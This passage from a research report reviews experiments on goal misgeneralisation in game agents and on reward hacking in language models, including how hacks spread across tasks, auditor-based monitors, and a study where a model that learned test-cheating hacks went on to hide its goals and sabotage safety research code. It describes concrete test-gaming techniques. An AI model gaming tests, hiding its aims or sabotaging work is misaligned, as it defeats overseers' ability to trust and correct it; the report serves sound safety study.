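Distinguishing cases are much easier to produce in video games than in long reports or software projects. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want, and in a simple game the reward can be exactly right in every level. Games are therefore well suited to testing breadth of situations by itself, because researchers can vary the levels without changing the scoring.

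### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their games, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps and became good at reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and still ran to the end.

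This training was broad in that the levels differed too much for the agent to succeed by memorising a route. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right earned the same reward as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues then repeated the training with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels. The agent missed the coin far less often, and randomising its position in more levels reduced the misses further.

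An agent that ignores coins still bumps into many of them, so the failure is easy to overlook. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained in the original way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept running right past the coin, so it may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

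Langosco and colleagues also tried to identify what their agent had learned to pursue. Their training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. In levels where the agent could walk through the end wall, the actor kept going through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's prediction typically peaked just before the wall. A single training run with a correct reward therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right for the actor and reaching the wall for the critic.

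The added levels need to differ more from the original ones in some games than in others. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and enlarged the region step by step. The mouse got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but it continued to use the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a smaller change was enough. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins in the rest of the level too. One possible reason is that a mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around loses very little if the cheese is two squares away, so training on such mazes would do little to discourage the habit.

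### Two theorems about rare levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define such levels precisely. They use "proxy goal" for an unintended aim, such as going to the corner. "Substitute aim" is a clearer name, because they never train the agent on this aim, whereas a proxy can also mean a score that training optimises.

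A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing, with margin C, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than C. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse pursuing the proxy goal can go to the corner and stay there, which usually makes the level distinguishing. But if walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns zero return on the true goal, so training on the level can't discourage any goal, however unusual the level looks.

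Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in deployment. Let V(π, D) be policy π's average return on the true goal over a mix of levels D, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V*(D) be the highest average return possible on that mix. Ordinary training is meant to maximise V on a fixed mix, but in practice it only gets within some small ε of V*(D).

According to the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the substitute aim perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

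V(π, training) ≥ V*(training) − ε

V(π, deployment) < V*(deployment) − βC

The proof starts from the fact that π loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training mix, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of levels, so its average loss there is more than βC. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.01 of the best return. A mouse that always goes to the corner instead of the cheese could then pass as fully trained. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing with a margin of 0.5, the same mouse falls more than 0.45 short of the best return in deployment.

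This theorem establishes only that training can end at such a policy. Whether it does depends on what the network learns most easily.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective. The regret of a policy is the return it misses:

G(π, D) = V*(D) − V(π, D)

An adversary, which is a program that chooses the training levels, looks for the mix on which the policy's regret is largest. Training then tries to make this largest regret as small as possible. If the policy can see the whole level, the smallest achievable value is zero, because a single policy can do the best thing in every level. The theorem is that if training comes within ε of this minimum, so that

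G(π, D) ≤ ε for the worst mix D

then

V(π, deployment) ≥ V*(deployment) − ε

This is because the adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so regret in deployment can't exceed regret on the worst mix. The share α no longer matters, because a mouse that ignores the cheese in distinguishing levels has a large regret on a mix made up entirely of them, even if such levels are extremely rare.

The guarantee follows almost immediately from the definition of regret, so the main difficulty that remains is finding a policy with low regret on every level. The guarantee also requires that the adversary can produce every level that might occur in deployment and that the reward is correct in all of them. It becomes weaker if the policy sees only part of a level, because no policy can act optimally in two levels that look the same but require different actions.

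### Three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also ran comparisons at 0% and 100%. After training, they measured each agent's return on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table gives the approximate share needed under domain randomisation, a standard method that draws training levels at random from a fixed mix.

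| Game | True goal | Substitute aim | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in a random place | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in separate places | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

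Below these shares, the agents still moved competently, but they pursued the substitute aim.

The regret-based methods store the 4,096 levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and train it on them. One version also makes small edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the new levels if their regret is high. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. The version with edits did well in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was a distinguishing level, provided it had the exact best return for each maze. In the two cheese games, the regret-based methods took about twice as long to run as random variation.

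The exact best return is available only because the mazes are simple enough for a program to solve. Otherwise the adversary has to estimate it, and the researchers used the highest return the agent had ever earned on that level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests. With only three chests, the agent is unlikely to earn a high return by chance, so its best result was probably low too, which made its regret look small. The adversary therefore didn't favour distinguishing levels, and the version with edits did worse than random variation. A company that chose training projects for its coding assistant this way could have the same problem. If the assistant had never repaired a project properly, its past scores wouldn't show that a better repair was possible.

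### What additional levels contribute

Even a large absolute number of distinguishing levels may not change what the agent learns. In Cheese in the Corner, random variation presented 256 mazes at a time for 128 steps each, which works out to roughly 1.6 million mazes over 200 million steps. When 1% of the mazes had the cheese in a random place, the mouse trained on about 16,000 of them and still learned to head for the corner.

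Longer training helped only slightly. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, random variation gradually stopped producing the wrong aim as training continued beyond 200 million steps. With fewer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of random variation achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million. If longer training reduces ε, the first theorem may explain why. The theorem no longer applies once ε is smaller than α, but reaching that point takes a great deal of training when α is tiny.

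When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the adversary create distinguishing levels by moving the cheese or changing the number of keys and chests, training worked even when the starting levels included none.

Training was much less successful when the adversary chose difficult levels, those with the lowest return, instead of those with the highest regret. In Cheese in the Corner, this adversary usually filled about 80% of its store with mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, although only about 18% of ordinary mazes were like that. The agents performed poorly even on ordinary levels. Selecting for regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when no agent could have done better.

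The share of distinguishing levels an agent needs also depends on how noticeable the substitute aim is. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the dish conspicuous by representing it six times in the agent's input and the cheese only once. When both appeared once, agents trained with random variation were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The 2% from CoinRun and the 1% and 10% from the mazes therefore apply only to those particular games, networks and amounts of training.

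Still, in all these experiments, varied situations correct an agent's aim through the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, while more levels of the usual kind mainly improve the agent's skill. A developer who trains a coding assistant on another million ordinary repositories should therefore expect a more capable assistant, but not necessarily one with a different aim.

### Aims left over from earlier training

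In the experiments so far, every level had the same true goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies agents that learn to pursue one object and then a different one. This partly tests task breadth, since the second stage changes what the agent has to do.

Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes that contained a single object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and rewarded each agent for reaching it. The main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 had one stage of training and 96 had a second stage with one of eight goal objects, which sometimes included the original one. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training, and ran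 100 episodes for each pair.

The training didn't determine which of two objects an agent should prefer, but the agents' choices were orderly. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs set aside for testing. The agents usually cared more about shape than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where a mouse trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict which feature of a rewarded object an agent will learn to pursue.

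After the second stage, agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first, even when the second object didn't have them. Agents whose training objects had more distinct features also pursued more kinds of object.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This report's simplified version treats all features alike. Suppose training raises the value of the rewarded object to 2 and divides the increase equally between its colour and its shape. After training on a red cross, "red" and "cross" are worth 1 each. If the second rewarded object is a black ring, "black" and "ring" also rise to 1, while "red" and "cross" stay at 1. The agent now values red rings and black crosses as highly as the two rewarded objects.

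If the second object is a red ring instead, its value starts at 1 because it is red. Training then adds only 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "ring". The repeated feature becomes stronger, and the new one gains half as much as it otherwise would. The real agents showed both effects. The order of the two stages also mattered when the objects shared a feature, although a version of the full model that ignored the order predicted the agents' preferences almost as well.

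The old aims probably survived because the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so an agent that still favored red crosses lost no reward. If the mazes had contained both objects and rewarded only the new one, going for the red cross would have put such an agent at a disadvantage.

Broad training can therefore add aims as well as correct them. The evidence is limited, because Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network, in one kind of maze and with at most two training stages. Extra aims are not always a fault, since a designer may want an agent to transfer what it has learned to similar objects. But an assistant trained on many tasks in turn could keep parts of several aims, each right for the task it was learned on but wrong for some later one.

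### The comparison with extremal Goodhart

Goal misgeneralisation differs from Goodhart's law in how the system scores on its training reward. As Langosco and colleagues point out, a system that exploits a badly specified reward scores highly on it, while a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly in new environments even on the reward it trained with. A developer can therefore see the CoinRun agent's failure by testing it on new levels with the original reward. But an assistant that exploits a flaw in its tests gets full marks on any test with the same flaw.

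The two also differ in what causes the new situation. Garrabrant counts only mismatches that optimisation itself produced, whereas in these experiments the researchers moved the coin. The boundary can be less clear in practice, because a policy that improves also changes which situations it meets. Suppose an agent trains in one large world where the coins in the easy rooms are always on the right. After more training, it becomes skilful enough to reach a distant room where the coin is on the left. Its own optimisation has taken it somewhere the old pattern fails, even though the reward is still correct.

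The failures in these games resemble extremal Goodhart because both involve extrapolating a pattern that holds throughout the training data but breaks outside it. In the example of the straight line fitted to part of a curve, the scorer extrapolated wrongly, while in these games the policy does.

The CoinRun critic is the closest parallel to a reward model, which is a learned predictor that a policy then optimises. The critic learned to predict reward from correct examples, and it gave high values to the end of the level with or without a coin. If a developer had used those predictions to score a new agent, that agent could have earned a high score by standing next to the wall, which would be an extremal Goodhart failure. By analogy, a developer might reduce extremal failure in a reward model by adding comparisons in which a short answer is better than a long one, or a plain answer better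 than a confident one. A few such comparisons could help more than many ordinary ones, but experiments on mazes cannot establish that.

The researchers used correct rewards in all of these experiments, and much of the improvement depends on this. If the game had also rewarded the agent for reaching the end wall, moving the coin would have done little to stop it from running there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in the rare situations their method targets.

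If the reward is faulty, choosing levels by regret could even make matters worse. An original extension of the second theorem shows this by replacing the true reward with the measured one. A policy with a regret of at most ε on the worst mix of levels must then be within ε of the highest measured return on every level. If some level contains an exploit that gains more than ε over honest play, the policy has to use it.

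Suppose that in one maze out of 1,000, a scoring fault gives a reward of 1 for touching a certain wall, while reaching the cheese gives 0.6. If training draws mazes at random, a mouse that always goes to the cheese loses only 0.0004 per maze on average, so it may never learn the exploit. But an adversary that measures regret would find a regret of 0.4 in that maze, select more mazes like it, and train the mouse on them until it touches the wall. An adversary that estimates regret from past results would do this only after the mouse had touched the wall once by accident. The same method that corrects a rare wrong aim when the reward is right would therefore teach the mouse to exploit a rare error in the reward. A developer who uses it should check the scoring of the levels the adversary selects before training on them.

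## Experiments on whether exploiting one score spreads to other tasks

A mouse that learns to touch a wall because the scorer wrongly rewards it gains nothing from the habit in mazes without that fault. A language model might learn a more general habit from a faulty scorer, such as looking for weaknesses in every scorer. A few tasks with exploitable scores in a broad training mix could then do harm well beyond those tasks.

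In an early test of whether exploiting one score spreads to other tasks, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), language-model assistants were trained in a series of increasingly exploitable environments, starting with simple specification gaming and ending with manipulation of the reward itself. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, success at the early forms made later exploitation more likely, and in some cases an assistant tampered with its reward without any training on that step.

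*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models on demonstrations of reward hacking in harmless, low-stakes tasks. According to the survey, these models went on to hack scorers in new environments, and some also misbehaved in ways largely unrelated to their training examples.

Both experiments were designed to teach exploitation. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the demonstrations in *School of Reward Hacks* were deliberate hacks. In an ordinary training mix, exploits are more likely to be rare and accidental, so it matters how few are enough to teach a model to exploit.

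### A number puzzle with two ways to pass

In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. Khalifa and colleagues turned it into a small programming task with two files. One contains the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other contains a test that checks the answer. The model returns its own version of both files.

The proxy is whether the returned test passes. The true reward is whether the model's answer solves the original problem. A separate program can compute the true reward exactly, but training never uses it. Passing the test without solving the original problem counts as reward hacking, and the model can do this only by altering the problem or the test.

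Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game even though the loophole was available to them throughout.

The team then added a common preparatory step, training the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They collected 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it could not find an answer, and about 1.2% of the remaining solutions, or nearly 190, were hacks. Filtering by the proxy couldn't remove these hacks because they all passed the test.

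After this step the models still hacked at a rate close to zero. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack before, hacked on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20%, so the same contamination affects models very differently. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data and repeated the training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model truly solved about 78% of problems, more than in any other condition.

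### How reinforcement learning amplifies a rare exploit

The training algorithm helps to explain how so few examples could have such a large effect. It has the model make eight attempts at each problem and reinforces each attempt according to its advantage over the others:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

In an example constructed for this report, one of the eight attempts is a hack. If the other seven fail, the hack has an advantage of about 2.6. If four of the seven succeed without hacking, its advantage falls to about 0.8. If all seven succeed, its advantage is zero and the update doesn't favor it. Training therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve.

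The model also has to find the exploit by chance. A model that hacks once in a thousand attempts will produce about 32 hacks in one pass through 4,000 problems, while one that hacks once in a million will probably produce none. Imitating the solutions may only have made some models hack often enough for the exploit to turn up during training.

Honest examples seem to partly counteract the hacked ones. Khalifa and colleagues prepared further sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and used them on three models of about 3 billion parameters. Larger shares of hacks generally made hacking start earlier. With a 5% share, Qwen2.5-3B ended at a hacking rate of about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, compared with 45–52% for the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at every share.

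Two comparisons across these experiments suggest that diluting hacks with honest examples matters. Llama-3.2-3B was one of the models that stayed below 20% after imitating the original solutions, although these included nearly twice as many hacks as the smaller set with a 5% share. Qwen2.5-3B, which had reached about 60% with no imitation step, hacked much less after imitating solutions that were 95% honest, presumably because it had also learned to play the game. The runs also differed in the amount of training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of dilution. The honest examples came from the same game as the hacks, so these comparisons don't show whether honest work on other tasks would have the same effect.

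### From the puzzle to ordinary programming

Khalifa and colleagues next gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and LeetCodeDataset, a harder collection. The models were shown up to three tests for each problem, with the rest hidden. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether a solution copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers designed to pass them. It was meant to ignore ordinary bugs. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

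The table gives the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests.

| Model | HumanEval, earlier | HumanEval, after reinforcement learning | LeetCodeDataset, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (untrained) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (untrained) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after imitation) | 17% | 10% |

These shares could rise without any additional hacking if training on the puzzle had made the models worse at programming, because fewer honest solutions would then pass. But the drop in ability would have to be very large. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with 3 hacks and 97 honest passes and still had 3 hacks after training, its honest passes would have to fall to about 5 for the share to reach 38%.

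The form of the exploit also changed between tasks. On the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost exclusively by altering the test, which is a causal failure. On HumanEval, the trained models wrote the expected answers into their programs, which fits the example of extremal failure where programs score highly by storing answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a disposition to exploit proxies, not just one technique. If they are right, separating the four Goodhart mechanisms during training gives limited protection, because a model that learns to exploit one can go on to exploit another.

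It is unclear how broad this disposition is. In both settings the model received a solution file and a test file, and the prompt stated that only passing the test would earn a reward. The model may have learned only to satisfy visible tests by any means, which is much narrower than a readiness to exploit any scorer. Khalifa and colleagues do not settle whether the behavior transfers beyond code, although Anthropic has looked for wider effects in its study of production reinforcement learning.

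They did find good evidence that rewarding the hacks caused the carry-over. In further runs, they subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked the puzzle. As the penalty grew, the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. The puzzles and the file format were the same in every run, so neither can explain this difference. The penalty is easy to apply in this environment because a simple comparison of files detects every hack, but it would be much harder to apply where an exploit leaves no such trace.

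### Between code, flattery and length

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared three exploits that look much less alike. They were sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), writing needlessly long answers, and gaming code tests.

A language model, the Hacker, was trained to score highly with a fixed reward model and avoid detection by a second network, the Auditor, which was learning at the same time to tell exploits from genuinely good answers. The Hacker was therefore deliberately trained to exploit, under more adversarial conditions than a developer would normally create. The table shows how often it exploited in domains it hadn't been trained in, and how often it did so after training in all three.

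| Trained to exploit | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tests | Sycophancy | 36.2% | 58.7% |
| Length | Sycophancy | 36.2% | 41.8% |
| All three | Sycophancy | 36.2% | 68.9% |
| Sycophancy | Code gaming | 4.2% | 28.3% |
| Length | Code gaming | 4.2% | 22.6% |
| All three | Code gaming | 4.2% | 59.7% |

The rise in code gaming after sycophancy training is more striking, since flattering a user and cheating on a test seem to have little in common. The rise in sycophancy is more ambiguous, because a model that gives up a correct answer may be seeking approval, or it may have become less certain of its answers after a lot of training on something else. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

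Training in all three domains had the largest effect, which Beigi and colleagues take as a sign that experience of exploitation compounds. The length domain supports this best: the exploitation rate was 52.3% after training on length alone and 78.1% after training on all three domains. However, the Hacker trained in all three domains showed no more sycophancy or code gaming than ordinary reinforcement learning with no Auditor to escape, which produced rates of 72.4% and 61.3% respectively. Beigi and colleagues don't report the training budget for each condition, so some of the increase could come from greater optimisation pressure.

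Their results on defence matter just as much for broad training. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score. It estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine, and a new policy then trains on a reduced reward:

adjusted reward = reward × A^γ

The exponent γ, set to 2 or 3, controls how much reward a suspicious answer loses. Among answers with very high rewards, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. The reward model had scored the two groups almost equally, so its activations contained information missing from its score.

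An Auditor trained in one domain could also recognise exploits in another, to a degree. Beigi and colleagues measured this by the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing. Within its own domain an Auditor reached 0.79 to 0.84. Between sycophancy and length it reached 0.75 to 0.77, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of the domains was code. The policies trained with each Auditor show a similar pattern:

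| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code tests | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An Auditor trained in all three domains did nearly as well in each as the specialist for that domain, so training a judge on varied exploits was clearly useful. But a defence trained on one kind of exploit can't be relied on to stop every other kind that spreads from it. Training on code gaming raised sycophancy by more than 20 points, and the Auditor trained on code gaming still left it at 54.8%. A developer who fixes the loopholes in coding tasks may therefore still have a sycophantic model. Beigi and colleagues add that the method can miss exploits that stem from flaws in the preference data.

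### One tendency or several

If exploitation were a single general tendency, a model that often uses one kind of loophole should also often use the others. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) make it possible to check this by planting loopholes in 21 text games. A program records every use, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion. In single-player games, a model could find the solution in a file or take advantage of a bug in the rules. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's private instructions or add to them.

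Twelve models played series of three games. How often they used a loophole varied a great deal from one loophole to another. Grok 4.1 Fast looked up solutions in 56% of series but never added to its opponent's instructions. GLM-5.1 read those instructions in 60% of series and looked up solutions in only 10%. GPT-5.4 never looked up a solution but used bugs in 28% of series.

Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's hacking in one setting doesn't predict its hacking in another. Correlations calculated for this report from their results support that conclusion. Across the twelve models, the rate of looking up solutions has a correlation of 0.01 with the rate of using bugs and 0.18 with the rate of reading the opponent's instructions. The correlation between using bugs and reading instructions is −0.29. These figures show no sign of a strong common tendency to hack, but they are rough because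 there are so few models and only five series per game. Some loopholes are also harder to find than others.

This means that a developer can't test a model for one exploit and infer that it won't use the others. It is still compatible with the transfer experiments, which measure a change within one model. Training on code gaming could raise a model's rate of exploiting every other loophole and still leave large differences between models, which come from the rest of their training.

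Exploits spread easily within a single run of similar games. When models played ten consecutive games of the word puzzle Wordle and could remember all earlier games, they often needed several games to discover the solution file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again. The models were not trained between games, so this kind of spreading requires only that the model remember what worked.

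### Hard tasks and explicit instructions

Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of three puzzles, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models hacked more often as the task got harder, on most of the puzzles.

Difficulty has a similar effect during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models that trained on easier coding problems were slower to learn to hack and ended up hacking less. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps made no significant difference, which suggests that a lack of training time doesn't explain the lower rate of hacking. The advantage formula predicts this pattern, and the finding supports the earlier argument that exploits are most dangerous on tasks beyond the system's ability.

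In the games Roth and colleagues used, telling the models to follow the rules lowered the hacking rate in all five models tested, and explicitly banning hacking lowered it further, though not to zero. Pressuring the models, even by telling them that their existence depended on winning, made little difference, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under pressure.

Such instructions can reduce honest success when they are part of training. Khalifa and colleagues used the puzzle prompt to tell Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to alter the test. Hacking quickly fell, but honest success also fell, to about 40% with a mild wording and to zero with a strict one. Penalising hacks reduced hacking more slowly but let honest performance keep improving.

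Some models may exploit a score only because nobody has told them the goal. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this in gridworlds, small text mazes whose visible reward can differ from a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns points for entering certain tiles in the right direction, so it can also collect points by stepping back and forth on one tile. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9 when it wasn't told the goal and 22 when it was told to complete laps. A version of the same model that reasons at length scored 48 without being told the goal, against a maximum of roughly 45 to 50. Not knowing the goal therefore explains part of the failure, and weaker reasoning probably explains some of the rest.

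Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on the visible reward. The models at first did badly on both this reward and the hidden score, but training created a gap between the two. After training on Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of visible reward but had a hidden score near 0. In another gridworld, a shortcut reduced the visible reward only when a supervisor was present. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the model's discovery of the shortcut, but it eventually settled on it anyway. In a third gridworld, where the visible reward matched the goal, the same training method worked well. Çağatan and Zhao did not test whether an exploit learned in one gridworld carries over to another, so their results bear only on how exploits arise.

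### The comparison that is missing

No known study varies the number of task types while holding the share of gameable tasks fixed. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks within one game. Beigi and colleagues went from one domain to three, but every domain was gameable, so the total number of exploits rose with the variety. These experiments show that exploitation can spread from one task to another, but not whether a training mix with a thousand kinds of task produces more spread than a mix with ten.

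Whether exploiting one score spreads to other tasks may depend on whether the gameable tasks share a flaw. Suppose 20% of task types are gameable and a fixed amount of training is split evenly among all types. If the gameable types share one flaw, it appears in 20% of training however many types there are. If each has its own flaw, ten task types contain two flaws, each appearing in 10% of training, while a thousand types contain 200 flaws, each appearing in 0.1%. With a thousand types, training would reinforce any particular exploit a hundred times less often than with ten, so only a general method of finding flaws could benefit from the variety.

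An experiment could compare these cases by training the same model on 10, 100 and 1,000 task types, once with a flaw shared by all the types and once with a separate flaw in each, and measuring its behaviour on new gameable tasks. If separate flaws led to less hacking as the number of types grew, breadth would be diluting the exploits. If hacking on the new tasks increased instead, the model would probably have learned the general method. The researchers would have to keep task difficulty constant, because a mix with more types can easily contain more problems that the model cannot solve honestly.

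## Experiments that broaden training in good conduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a language model learn to cheat on programming tests. The model went on to lie about its goals and sabotage code in settings that had no tests to cheat on. The researchers also compared several remedies, including more varied safety training.

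### From cheating on tests to sabotage

MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught the model about three hacks. In one version of the experiment, they trained it on invented documents, such as articles and blog posts, that described the hacks. In another, they described the hacks in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the hacks worked on them.

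All three hacks are causal failures. The first returns an object that evaluates as equal to anything a test compares it with. The second ends the program early with a status code for success. The third adds a configuration file that makes the testing software report failures as passes.

The model began to misbehave in other ways at about the point in training when it learned to hack. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, says that when a user asked about its goals, the model would reason privately that it really wanted as much reward as possible and that people would dislike this. It then answered that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant. MacDiarmid and colleagues found such reasoning in about half of its responses to questions like this. When they had the model work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to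 sabotage the work 12% of the time.

This misconduct is closer to adversarial Goodhart than the hacks are, because a model needs some idea of what a questioner wants to hear in order to hide a goal from them. Training had rewarded only the hacks, so the deception must have come from how the model generalised. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they first saw it in models that were trained on insecure code and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Evans's leading explanation is that the model changes its idea of the character it is playing, because an assistant that cheats on code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a strange character. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* partly supports this. It reports that a model can learn only the narrow bad behaviour, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

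The effect varies a great deal between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. When the models knew the hacks only from documents, two learned to hack. Wider misconduct was uneven. One of the worst models misbehaved at an average rate of 12.8% across six tests, but about five-sixths of that came from a single test in which it could frame a colleague. It did so 65% of the time, and 39% of the time in a second run of the same training. In two models, the documents alone increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Some of the damage may therefore come from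 reading about hacking rather than from earning rewards for it.

### Safety training that reached only chat

MacDiarmid and colleagues next gave the misaligned model standard safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with tools.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that people often overlook this kind of gap. Researchers usually ask whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it also has to carry over when the model runs in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps.

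Evans describes a smaller experiment with the same pattern. His team trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, when they included something poisonous. The model then answered most questions well. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to make money in the maritime industry. The good recipes had limited the misalignment to topics related to the sea without removing it. Corrective training on good behaviour had a similar effect in other experiments, and misconduct often returned when a prompt resembled the original bad data. By this reasoning, chat-style safety training may teach a model to behave well only in chat.

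MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked, including preventing the model from hacking and broadening the safety training beyond chat-like prompts. The success of the second is the most direct evidence that broader conduct training reduces adversarial failure, because safety training on chat-like prompts alone had left the agentic misconduct in place.

The third remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable. This cut the final misalignment by 75–90%, although the model hacked in more than 99% of cases, so learning to hack with permission apparently didn't teach it to misbehave in general. The result may not be robust. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on one open model, and on two tests the inoculating prompts produced the most misconduct, though they call these results unclear. *Inoculation Midtraining with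 Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares the method with training on specially written documents beforehand. Misalignment spread in at least one run with inoculation prompting, whereas the best set of documents contained it in every run.

Preventing hacks protects both the developer's goal and the model's conduct, but developers have to know what the hacks are. Inoculation protects the model's conduct, but the model still writes worthless code. More varied safety training also reduces hacking only if the model comes to treat hacking as misconduct.

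### Widening the decisions and the contexts

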